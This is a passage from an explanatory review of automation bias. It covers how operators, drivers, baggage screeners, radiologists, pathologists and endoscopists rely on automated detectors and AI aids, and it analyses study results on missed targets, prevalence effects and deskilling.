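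This is evidence against the idea that operators had found the best trade-off, but it doesn't show that they did much wrong. They may have saved effort, which neither score measures. Participants in the 1992 experiment were also told to focus on tracking and fuel because the software would handle the gauges, and then told to supervise the software. Those who focused on tracking and fuel were following the first instruction. The students with the 93.75% reliable alarm estimated its reliability at 87%, so overestimating it probably wasn't why they missed half of its failures.

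To find out whether operators check automation too rarely, a study has to compare how often they look with how often they ought to look. Measuring how often they look requires eye tracking or some other record of checking, because a person can look often and still miss a failure, or look rarely and catch one by luck. Working out how often they ought to look requires the failure rate, the time for which a failure stays visible, and agreed values for the harm of missing a failure and of neglecting other work. Researchers should also ask people how reliable they think the machine is, because someone who samples correctly for the wrong failure rate needs better information rather than reminders to be vigilant. Another test is to have one person supervise several machines at once. *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019)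 used displays that were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable side by side, which lets researchers check whether people look most at the display that fails most. Researchers could also pay people more for each failure they catch, since a rational sampler should then look more often.

### Machines that do more of the work

The 1993 engine monitor corrected the faults it found, while the students' alarm only pointed them out. Researchers call this a difference in the degree of automation, which rises as a machine goes from collecting information to interpreting it, then to choosing an action and carrying it out. In a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey found that a higher degree of automation improved performance while the machine worked and tended to reduce workload. But when the machine failed, performance was worse and people had a poorer grasp of the situation. Some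 researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. The harm was most likely where the machine went from analysing information to selecting actions.

Jamieson and Skraaning challenged this conclusion in 2020. They studied nuclear plant operators in realistic control-room simulations and did not find the expected trade-off. Professional operators have years of training and know a plant from many instruments, so they depend much less on one machine than a student with four gauges and a joystick does. But such experiments can recruit few crews, so they may miss a moderate effect. The disagreement matters to anyone who wants to use a laboratory value of b for a control room. The estimates above come from people who had known the system for a few hours at most, and control-room operators might do better or worse.

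### Drivers who supervise

Partial driving automation gives the same job to people with much less training than pilots. The system steers and controls the speed, and the driver must supervise it and take over when necessary. Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi (2024) note in *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving* that studies have found drivers may look away from the road more when such a system is on. The researchers wanted to know whether these drivers also take in more of what they look at, which the researchers consider more dangerous. An eye tracker alone cannot answer this, because people can look at something without noticing it.

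A University of Twente thesis, *Gaze behavior, skin conductance, and trust in automation*, compared people in an automated vehicle that performed perfectly with people in one that performed poorly. The first group trusted the vehicle more, and participants with higher trust tended to score lower on the measure of gaze. The thesis concludes that gaze is a reliable indicator of trust. Showing that the better vehicle made people look less would require a direct comparison of gaze in the two groups.

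Drivers also have less time to notice a failure than the operators in the gauge experiments. Someone who glances at random moments, once every five seconds on average, has an 86% chance of seeing a malfunction that stays visible for 10 seconds. If a car drifts out of its lane and the driver has two seconds to notice, the same habit gives her a 33% chance of noticing in time. Glancing that often would be reasonable for a fuel gauge, but it is dangerous on a road unless failures are so rare that the remaining risk is acceptable.

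An operator's own experience may mislead her about how rare failures are. Tan and colleagues describe automation that becomes less reliable without any sign, so that people have to infer the change from a few scattered errors while they carry on with their work. A driver can face the same problem when she leaves her usual route, even if nothing is wrong with the car. After a hundred trouble-free trips on a motorway, she has learned very little about how the system handles faded lane markings.

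## Luggage screening and the search for rare targets

Luggage screeners get little practice at noticing bombs because nearly every bag is harmless. People who search for rare targets miss a larger share of them than people who search for common ones, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. A detection aid can cause or weaken this effect by changing how often its user comes across a target.

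### What happens when targets are rare

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated the effect in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. When the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, a later paper on mammography. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people in such experiments can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of images or fewer.

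Much of the effect comes from a shift in people's threshold for reporting a target. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes how searchers usually behave when targets are rare. They are less willing to report one, so they miss more targets but raise fewer false alarms. They also declare images clear sooner and look at fewer of the objects in them. Some of this is rational, since an ambiguous shape is less likely to be a gun when guns are rare. But an airport wants a lower threshold than the one that produces the fewest mistakes, because a missed bomb is much worse than a needless bag search. The role of early stopping is disputed. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* argues that it does not explain the effect in moving displays.

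Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) write in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that trained airport screeners show the effect too. *Individual differences* mentions miss rates as high as 95% among baggage screeners, but a high miss rate alone does not demonstrate a prevalence effect. Demonstrating one requires testing professionals on the same targets when those targets are rare and when they are common.

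For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital screening service. They added them over nine months, slowly enough to leave the overall prevalence of cancer almost unchanged. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a separate session. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in the clinic than in that session, where half the cases had cancer.

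### How a machine changes prevalence

Some machines clear most harmless cases before a person sees them. In *Improving Security Training Through Real-World Image Interpretation*, written for the scanner manufacturer Smiths Detection, Simpson says that AI now makes most routine decisions in many airports, leaving screeners with the uncertain ones.

Suppose that 20 of 100,000 bags contain a weapon, and that a screener who looks at every bag misses 30% of the weapons, or six. A filter is then added that clears 90% of the harmless bags and, by mistake, one bag with a weapon. The screener now has 19 weapons to find in about 10,000 bags, which raises prevalence from 0.02% to 0.19%. If she still misses 30%, as in the fixed-reader forecast, she and the filter together miss 6.7 weapons, slightly more than she missed without it. If the higher prevalence lowers her miss rate to 20%, they miss 4.8, which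 is fewer than she missed without it.

Her miss rate may not fall that far. The 2005 experiment compared target prevalences of 1% and 50%, but weapons in this example are very rare even after filtering. The bags that a filter cannot clear are also likely to be cluttered, which makes them harder to search.

A machine that catches nearly every target makes targets rarer among the cases it leaves to the person. Suppose an airport sends every bag flagged by its explosives detector straight to a manual search, and the screener examines only the rest. Of 100,000 bags, 1,000 contain explosives, nearly all of them simulated for testing, and the detector flags 5% of the other bags. If the detector catches 80% of the explosives, the screener has 200 left to find among 94,250 bags, or 0.21%. If a new version catches 98%, the screener has 20 left among 94,070 bags, or 0.02%.

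The screener might miss 40% of the explosives that the old version missed and 60% of those that the new one missed. Total misses would then fall from 80 to 12, rather than to the 8 forecast by assuming a fixed reader, whose miss rate stays at 40%. As with the highly reliable automation described earlier, the new version would be better even if its user caught none of its misses. But an attacker who learned which kind of explosive the detector overlooks would use that kind, and only a screener who almost never sees one could catch it.

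### An explosives detector at three settings

Many airports leave more of the decision to the screener. The detector draws a red frame around anything that might be explosive, and the screener decides whether the bag needs a search. *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance* (Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2020) reports a test of 122 professional screeners on a simulation of this task. They looked for guns, knives, complete bombs and bare explosives. A bare explosive has no battery, wires or detonator and often looks like a harmless organic mass.

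The researchers compared three versions of the detector, whose settings appear in CASRA's *Science & Security* (2021), a newsletter from a Swiss centre for security research. The first resembled the equipment then in use. The second distinguished explosives from harmless material equally well but had a stricter threshold. The third simulated a policy of using the existing detector on only a quarter of bags, chosen by risk.

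| | Current detector | Stricter threshold | On for a quarter of bags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosives the machine flags | 86% | 60% | 21% |
| Explosive-free bags it flags | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| Share of alarms that are true | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| Share of alarms that screeners accepted | 28% | 48% | 32% |

Much of the difference in the last row could arise even if false alarms did not make screeners distrust the system. Screeners who always accepted 70% of true alarms and 10% of false ones would accept 28% of all alarms if 30% were true, and 40% if half were true. On these invented figures, distrust would explain at most 8 of the 20 percentage points between the first two versions.

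With the current detector, screeners ignored about half of the true alarms on bare explosives, so screener and detector together caught fewer of these than the detector would have caught alone. Hügli and colleagues call this a strong cry-wolf effect. Screeners had much less trouble with complete bombs, catching between 79% and 88% of them in all conditions, even where the detector flagged only 21%.

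The fixed-reader forecast therefore works well for complete bombs, because screeners recognise most of them with or without a red frame. It is less reliable for bare explosives. If the machine flags 86% of them and screeners accept half of these alarms, together they catch 43 of every 100, plus any that the screeners find unaided. The stricter version flags only 60, but it would do just as well if screeners accepted 72% of its true alarms. A forecaster who measured that 72% and assumed it would stay the same at the lower threshold would predict 62 catches instead of 43. CASRA reports large benefits for bare explosives from both versions, but distrust could cancel the gain from the extra sensitivity if it reduced acceptance from 72% to 50%.

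The forecast for false alarms is close to the result. The current detector flags 15 more of every 100 harmless bags than the stricter one. If screeners accept one in ten of these false alarms, the joint false-alarm rate should rise by no more than 1.5 percentage points. In the experiment, the joint rate was about the same with all three versions of the detector, and slightly higher than the screeners' rate without one.

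The comparison between versions is not very precise because each group was small. *Human-automation interaction in a simulated cabin baggage screening task*, an abstract that appears to describe the same experiment, lists four groups, including one without a detector, which would mean about 30 people in each.

The experiment may also have made the detector look more trustworthy than it is at a checkpoint. The shares of true alarms in the table imply that about 8% or 9% of the images contained explosives. At a checkpoint, 1% to 2% do, including tests. If 1% of images contained explosives, about 4% of the current detector's alarms and about 11% of the stricter detector's alarms would be true. Screeners would have even more reason to dismiss alarms, and would probably dismiss more true ones.

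CASRA recommends that airports tell screeners to send every flagged bag for a search when fewer than half of the alarms are true. At real prevalence, this rule would apply to all three versions. It is practical only for a detector with few false alarms, because airports can search about 5% of bags without extra staff but not 20%.

### Bombs in laptops

The same three researchers later made the task harder by building bombs, guns and knives into laptops and other electronic devices (Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2022, *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*). They gave some screeners a detector that flagged 75% of the bombs and 9% of the other images, and told them these rates beforehand. One group saw the devices in separate trays and another saw them inside packed bags. A third group saw the trays without a detector.

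The results include both conditional miss rates used in the 2003 mammogram model. With trays, screeners missed 42% of the flagged bombs and 60% of the unflagged ones, for a joint miss rate of about 47%. With packed bags, they missed 54% and 82%, or 61% jointly. If screeners behaved the same way with a detector that flagged every bomb, they would still miss 42% in trays and 54% in bags. Searching every flagged tray or bag would reduce misses far more. If the search always found the bomb and screeners treated unflagged items as before, the joint miss rates would be 15% for trays and about 21% for bags.

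Huegli and colleagues attribute the misses on unflagged bombs to overreliance on the detector. That may be right, but each screener saw only four unflagged bombs, and these may have been hard to spot even without the detector. But when screening trays, screeners who had the detector found more bombs than those who did not.

Where a detector's false alarms fall can also change what people find, even if its error rates stay the same. In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) tested 99 screeners with a detector that flagged 75% of bombs and raised 32 false alarms. In one group, all the false alarms fell on bags without any prohibited item. In the others, some or all of them fell on harmless objects in bags that also held a gun or a knife. Screeners in these groups found about 8 percentage points fewer knives. The frames marking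 the false alarms may have drawn their attention away from the knife, or they may have stopped searching once they had dealt with the alarm. They trusted the detector no less, so a questionnaire about trust would not have revealed the problem.

### Wording and warnings

The message accompanying an alarm can also matter. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, ran four experiments with a total of 152 people with no medical expertise. Each person searched 300 mammograms, 30 of which contained a cancer the researchers had pasted in. The simulated machine always flagged 20 of the 30 cancers and 90 of the 270 normal images. It displayed a written verdict beside the image, and only the wording differed between experiments.

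| | Message on flagged images | Message on the other images |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | "Cancer Present" | None |
| Experiment 2 | "Cancer Likely" | None |
| Experiment 3 | "Cancer Present" | "Cancer Absent" |
| Experiment 4 | "Cancer Likely" | "Cancer Not Likely" |

People missed more cancers when every image had a message than when only flagged images did. An explicit all-clear seems to discourage searching more than the absence of a message does, although both carry the same information. False alarms did not differ significantly between the two conditions.

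Experiment 1 produced the fewest misses overall, even though the definite wording widened the gap between people's miss rates on flagged and unflagged cancers, which Patterson and Kunar use as their measure of overreliance. The machine flagged two cancers for every one it missed, so a fall in the miss rate on flagged cancers prevented twice as many misses as an equal rise on unflagged ones added. A designer who chose among the four designs only to minimise overreliance might therefore have rejected the one with the fewest misses.

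The ranking needs confirmation. In Experiment 2, people missed more of the flagged cancers than of the unflagged ones, and the researchers could not explain why. Also, no group worked without a machine, and a prevalence of 10% is still far above that of ordinary screening.

Patterson and Kunar also describe an earlier study by Kunar and Watson (2023), which found that people relied less on a detection aid and tended to search more thoroughly when told it was less accurate. A warning might therefore have reduced the harm in the British experiments on missed cancers. But people told to ignore the marks on an image still gave the marked areas priority, so they found marked cancers more easily and missed more of the others.

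### A reading list that was half cancers

Prevalence and machine advice can move a reader's threshold in opposite directions. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used the mammograms of 758 women from a Swedish screening programme, half of whom were diagnosed with cancer within two years. Three radiologists, who did not know this proportion, read the mammograms in pairs and settled doubtful cases by discussion. They read them first without AI and then, at least six weeks later, with an AI system that scored each case and marked suspicious areas. The researchers compared both sets of decisions with those from the original screening.

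| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening, low prevalence | 61% | 98% |
| Study readers without AI, half cancers | 81% | 67% |
| Study readers with AI, half cancers | 75% | 86% |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% |

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think that the study readers gradually realised how common cancer was and unconsciously became more willing to recall women. The AI then made them less willing. Its threshold came from ordinary screening, where it matched the specificity of an average radiologist, so it flagged far fewer cases than the readers did. With the AI, they caught 16 cancers they had missed before but missed 39 they had caught, a net loss of 23. They also made 71 fewer false recalls.

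A change of threshold cannot fully explain the first difference, because it would not affect d′, the readers' ability to tell cancer from healthy tissue. The figures imply that d′ fell from about 2.4 in the original screening to 1.3 in the study. The original radiologists were different people and knew about the women's symptoms and earlier biopsies, which probably explains some of the gap. The comparison with and without AI is better controlled because the same radiologists read the same images, though always in the same order.

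This result matters for clinics that use AI to sort women into lists by risk. Radiologists reading the high-risk list will probably recall women more readily than before, and Al-Bazzaz and colleagues expect those reading the low-risk list to recall them less readily. A forecast based on how radiologists read an unsorted list would be wrong about both groups of radiologists. If the AI also advises the radiologists, its threshold will affect their decisions too, and a threshold chosen for ordinary screening may be too strict for women at high risk.

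### Artificial threats

Airports can raise the prevalence of targets with threat image projection, which inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or explosive into the image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who reports the inserted item learns at once that it was artificial. Together with covert tests, the technique raises the share of bags that appear to hold a prohibited item to between 2% and 4%. Many countries require it, mainly for training and for checking each screener's performance. Screeners whose monthly scores are too low may have to retrain.

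Becker and colleagues tested whether such insertions also improve the search for real targets. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. Adding 50 displays with known targets, each followed by feedback, raised the share of ordinary targets the students found without increasing false alarms. The improvement did not depend on whether the added displays were scattered through the session or placed in a single block in which half the displays had a target.

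Their second experiment revealed a serious limit. People now searched for both Ts and Os, and the researchers varied the share of each letter among the inserted targets. The more often a letter was inserted, the better people became at finding it, but the insertions did not help at all with a letter that was never inserted. Eye tracking in a third experiment suggested why. After the insertions, people looked first at items that resembled the target they had met most often, but they did not inspect more items. A final experiment indicated that the insertions work by making targets seem more common, not through feedback alone.

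The evidence from other studies is mixed. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies for the prevalence effect, and according to *Individual differences*, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find more of the rare ones. Those bursts also increased false alarms. The result for letters may differ because a T is hardly ever ambiguous, while many objects in luggage are. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening, so a service that already has two readers may gain little. The scores may also not be a sound basis for judging screeners, since the thesis *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that researchers have not confirmed their reliability or validity.

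If the benefit is as specific as the letter experiments suggest, an airport with a good explosives detector should insert the kinds of explosive its detector tends to miss, and show them without a red frame. In the earlier example, the new detector left 20 explosives in 94,070 bags. About 180 insertions, or one in every 520 bags, would bring prevalence back to its level with the old detector.

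## Doctors reading images with current AI

The marking software in the British experiments is more than twenty years old. Hospitals now use AI based on neural networks, which is generally more accurate and often gives a suspicion score to each marked area or to the whole examination. It leaves fewer cancers unmarked, but readers may still do worse on the ones it misses.

### Fourteen cancers the AI missed

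In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the UK's NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read the same 60 mammograms twice. They first read them without AI, then six weeks later with Lunit's commercial system, which marked every area that scored at least 10 out of 100 for suspicion. The researchers deliberately included many of the AI's mistakes: 14 cancers it missed and 14 mammograms of healthy women that it marked. The system correctly marked the other 26 cancers and left the other six healthy women's mammograms unmarked.

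| Median result | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity on the 14 cancers the AI missed | 71% | 39% |
| Specificity on the 14 healthy women it marked | 21% | 39% |

Of the 14 cancers the AI missed, a reader with the median sensitivity would find 10 without the AI and only five or six with it. The British experiment of 2004 found a similar drop but compared two groups of readers, whereas in this study the same people read the images with and without the AI.

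The second row is harder to explain, since a false mark should make a false recall more likely. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one healthy woman whose images the AI had marked in three places, two with a score of 35% and one with 10%. Six of the ten readers marked something for recall without the AI, but only two did with it. Perhaps the low scores reassured them.

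Readers may also have been more reluctant to recall anyone in the second session, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity. All ten used the AI second, so any effect of the order is mixed up with the effect of the AI. Their sensitivity on the 26 correctly marked cancers would be a useful check, because general reluctance should have lowered that too.

Taib and colleagues advise manufacturers to prioritize reducing missed cancers, since readers may dismiss false alarms, but to avoid adding marks. Readers took a median of 34 seconds over cases with four or more marks and 25 seconds over cases with none. Lowering the threshold would reduce missed cancers but add marks, so meeting both conditions requires a better algorithm. The advice also assumes that readers will go on dismissing false alarms if the balance of errors changes. In the laboratory study by Zheng's group described earlier,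 poorer marking made radiologists miss more cancers in the unmarked areas.

### Where the readers looked

An eye tracker recorded the readers' fixations, which are brief pauses of the eyes on one spot. When the AI missed a cancer, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with the AI and 0.47 without it. When it marked a healthy woman's mammogram, the average fixation lasted 0.54 seconds with the AI and 0.56 without it. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers' interpretation that readers searched less when the AI failed to highlight the right place and reviewed its false alarms more superficially.

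These changes are very small. The first amounts to about one fewer fixation over half a minute, while the median reader missed four or five more of the 14 cancers. Less looking could explain those misses only if the missing fixations would have fallen on the cancers, and an average over the whole image does not show whether they would have. A reader could also look straight at a cancer and dismiss it because the AI had left it unmarked, which would hardly change her fixation rate. So it is still unclear whether readers stop searching too soon or reject what they find.

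Taib and colleagues report that readers' gaze changed only when the AI was wrong, but the readers could not know when that was. If the lack of a mark makes them search less, it should do so whether or not the woman has cancer. The set contained only six unmarked healthy women, so a change in how readers searched their images would have been hard to detect.

An earlier study of 12 radiologists and 150 mammograms found a clearer shift of attention. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports that radiologists with AI spent more time on the areas it flagged and less on the rest of the breast. Hall (2025) reports that their total reading time, sensitivity and specificity did not differ from unaided reading. This shift makes sense if most cancers lie in the flagged areas, but a cancer elsewhere gets less attention.

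In an editorial on the 2026 study, the radiologist Paola Clauser warned that people who are used to a good system might not notice if its performance changed after an update to the AI or to the mammography machine. She recommended that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of cases from its own population. These tests would reveal a change in the AI's error rates, but not in the readers'.

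### Experiments with planted errors

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. They had to assign each mammogram to a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a chance to build trust in the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the right category. Its group sizes come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release by the Radiological Society of North America.

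| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group of radiologists was right less than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were also more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that was too high on the scale.

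Unlike a real AI's errors, these did not have to fall mostly on the hardest images, because the researchers chose which suggestions would be wrong. The experiment had no unaided readings, a limitation noted in Diagnostic Imaging's report, so it cannot show whether the suggestions did more harm than good. The inexperienced group was right about 62% of the time over the 40 mammograms. The suggestions, though very unreliable, helped if the group would have been right only 55% of the time alone, but did a lot of damage if it would have been right 75% of the time.

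*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* reports a pilot experiment on chest X-rays that included unaided readings. Radiologists missed 2.7% of abnormal cases without AI and between 20.7% and 33.0% when the AI wrongly reported no abnormality, depending on the experimental condition. False alarms from the AI raised the radiologists' own false-alarm rate from 51.4% to more than 80%. Taib and colleagues found the opposite with scored marks on mammograms, so the effect of an AI's false alarms probably depends on the task and on what the reader sees.

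Other results also suggest that the way AI advice is displayed matters. In an experiment by Pesapane and colleagues, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, radiologists who saw wrong AI advice before reading the image followed it in 36.1% of cases. The figure was 17.8% when the advice came with heatmaps showing which parts of the image had influenced the AI. Reading the image before seeing the advice gave little protection, as radiologists who did so still changed their answers to match wrong advice in 33.9% of cases.

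### Readers given a better or a worse AI

Each of these experiments measures how people respond to wrong outputs at a single error rate, usually one far above that of AI in clinical use. In the set of images used by Taib and colleagues, the AI missed 35% of the cancers and wrongly flagged 70% of the healthy women. Their readers also had little experience with such systems, so they had little chance to form habits in using one. Researchers have to vary the accuracy to find out how readers respond to a more accurate product.

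Lee, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of human-AI Interaction on detection of malignant lung nodules*, tested two versions of a system for chest X-rays, one trained on the full data set and the other on a tenth of it. Thirty readers first examined 120 X-rays, half of them from patients with lung cancer, without AI. The researchers then divided the readers into two groups of equal skill and gave each group one version, without telling them that there were two.

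Readers' sensitivity rose from 53% to 63% and their specificity from 88% to 94% when they used the more accurate version of the AI, according to RSNA's *High Accuracy AI Improves Lung Cancer Detection* (2023). Neither improved with the weaker version. The better version's extra training data had helped most with cancers of intermediate difficulty. It detected 93% of these, compared with 50% for the weaker version, while both detected nearly all the easy ones. This fits the 2003 model, in which an improvement matters most where readers need the help.

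Together, the detection rates for easy, intermediate and hard cancers imply that the better version detected about 78% of all the cancers, but its users reported only 63%. They must therefore have rejected nearly a fifth of its correct marks, or more if they found any cancers it had missed. Persuading these readers to accept more of the AI's correct marks would probably have helped more than improving the AI further.

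Readers changed their answer to follow the better AI in 67% of cases and the weaker one in 59%. Chang Min Park, the study's lead author, sees this as a sign of greater trust in an accurate system, but the difference could also arise if readers treated both systems the same way. A correct suggestion is easier to believe because the reader can look again and see the nodule. If readers accepted the same share of correct suggestions from both systems, and the same smaller share of wrong ones, they would still follow the better AI more often because more of its suggestions are correct.

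Park also concluded that AI helps only if it performs at least as well as the person using it. Two versions of one system are not enough to support a general rule, and a weaker AI can still help if it catches the cancers the doctor tends to overlook.

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* separates the effect of an AI's threshold from the behaviour of its users. Either an AI or a person read each mammogram first, and a human second reader then saw that opinion. The AI was as sensitive as the human first readers but less specific at the chosen threshold, and final decisions were less accurate when it read first (80.8% correct, against 85.0% when a person did). Yet the second readers had about twice the odds of correcting a wrong first opinion if it came from the AI. They were more sceptical of the AI than of a colleague, but it gave them more false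 alarms to correct.

People are not always more suspicious of AI than of human experts. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy about as much whether they believed it came from an AI or from a human expert.

### From test sets to screening programmes

The older marking software became common in the United States before anyone knew how it would perform in everyday use. Lehman and colleagues (2015) compared US screening mammograms that radiologists had read with the software to ones read without it, and found no improvement in accuracy. Reader studies and the manufacturers' calculations of preventable misses had suggested that it would help.

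Forecasts for current AI can also assume that readers will behave the same way once the AI is introduced. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* used 115,973 old NHS mammograms to simulate replacing the second reader with Google's AI. In the simulation, reading time fell by 32% and cancer detection rose by 17.7%. But the first readers had made their decisions without knowing that an AI would check their work, and they might behave differently if they knew. In a trial run at 12 sites, the new data differed enough from the old that the AI's threshold needed recalibration, so an AI's error rates can change even if nobody updates it.

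The best evidence from a working programme comes from Sweden's Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026), in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, describe the procedure. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read the rest. The radiologists looked at the images first without the AI's marks, then with any it had made.

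Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. Interval cancers are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years. The detection figures in the first row come from Sánchez's review.

| | AI-supported | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
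| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI-supported screening detected more cancers without increasing false alarms, and it cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The result still met the trial's goal of ruling out a 20% increase.

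This is compatible with readers missing many more of the cancers that the AI misses. Suppose that the AI left a tenth of the cancers unmarked, and that the absence of a mark lowered readers' sensitivity to these by 32 percentage points, as in the experiment by Taib and colleagues. In the AI group, 795 cancers per 100,000 women were found at screening or afterwards. About 80 of these would have been unmarked, and readers would have missed about 25 that they could otherwise have caught. But screening still detected 140 more cancers per 100,000 women in the AI group than in the control group, so the gain on other cancers would have been about 165. If all 25 missed cancers surfaced before the next round, they would make up about a sixth of the interval cancers in the AI group. A programme that improves on the old one may therefore still miss many cancers that readers could have caught.

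(The loss of 32 points is probably too high for this calculation. Radiologists in the trial looked at the images before seeing any marks, and cancers that an AI misses in ordinary screening may be harder to see than those in the test set.)

We cannot tell how large this loss was, because the trial compared two complete ways of organising screening. Some of the benefit may come from giving high-risk examinations to two readers who know that cancer is more common in this group. Part of the harm may also be unrelated to trust, since a woman whose cancer gets a low AI score loses her second reader even if the first searches as carefully as ever.

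Finding more cancers at screening raises the measured sensitivity, even if those cancers would not otherwise have appeared as interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers found at screening with AI were of this kind. Random assignment should have made the two groups about equally likely to have cancer, yet the total of screening and interval cancers was 7.95 per 1,000 women with AI and 6.76 without. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and others might never have caused trouble. At the trial's interim analysis, the AI group had 60 cancers in situ, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue, compared with 38 in the control group. Conti and colleagues note that this could mean more overdiagnosis. The trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

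Breast screening programmes in Denmark and Germany have also reported higher detection with AI. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* gives detection rates per 1,000 screenings of 8.2 with AI and 7.0 without it in Denmark, and 6.7 with AI and 5.7 without it in a German study of 463,094 women. Neither comparison was randomised.

A much smaller experiment shows both the harm and the benefit. Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, asked eight pathologists to examine 115 slides of tissue from the larynx, with and without AI, in random order. The pathologists' sensitivity to invasive cancer was 82.7% without AI and 88.8% with it, or about 54 misses compared with 35 over 312 readings of cancer slides.

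The AI had a sensitivity of 84.6%, missing the cancer on 6 of the 39 cancer slides. With AI, the pathologists missed the cancer in 19 of their 48 readings of those six slides (40%), but in only about 6% of their readings of the other cancer slides. In five of the 19, the same pathologist had recognised the cancer without AI. Even if the AI caused all five errors, it prevented far more. The AI gave all six of its wrong answers a low confidence score, but the less experienced pathologists did not take this into account.

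### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

Using AI may also change how doctors read images when it is off. In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark possible growths on the screen during the examination. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma or cancer.

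*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. Afterwards, the AI was on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, to give the doctors time to get used to the system. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

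The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, barely changed, from 0.062 to 0.063 per examination, but they were too rare for this to be very reassuring.

A before-and-after comparison cannot show that the AI caused the fall. The later patients were younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and adenomas are less common in younger people. But more of the later patients were men, who have more adenomas, and the association remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Adjusting for why the patients came is harder, because the reason was unknown for 37% of them. Sánchez adds that seasonal variation or some other trend could also explain the fall.

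Another possible explanation is that the doctors were busier in the later period and had less time or energy for each patient. The paper's data include 795 examinations from the earlier period and 1,382 from the later one. The later count includes examinations with AI but excludes the first 100 at each centre.

In an interview with The Hospitalist, the researchers said that the fall was larger at centres that started with higher detection rates. They took this as evidence that even highly skilled doctors are affected. Regression to the mean would produce the same pattern, and it may also have affected the results for the best readers in the British trial.

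Even if the AI did cause the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word for it. The doctors had practised for an average of 27.6 years and seem unlikely to have lost much skill in three months. They may instead have become used to waiting for the AI's marks and looked less actively without them. In one published response, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the bowel wall when they had AI. Such a habit might disappear after a few weeks without the AI, sooner than a lost skill would recover.

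van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, argue that doctors may simply put their effort elsewhere when a tool reliably does part of the job. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is absent or misleading. They recommend regular practice with the AI off and separate checks of performance with and without it.

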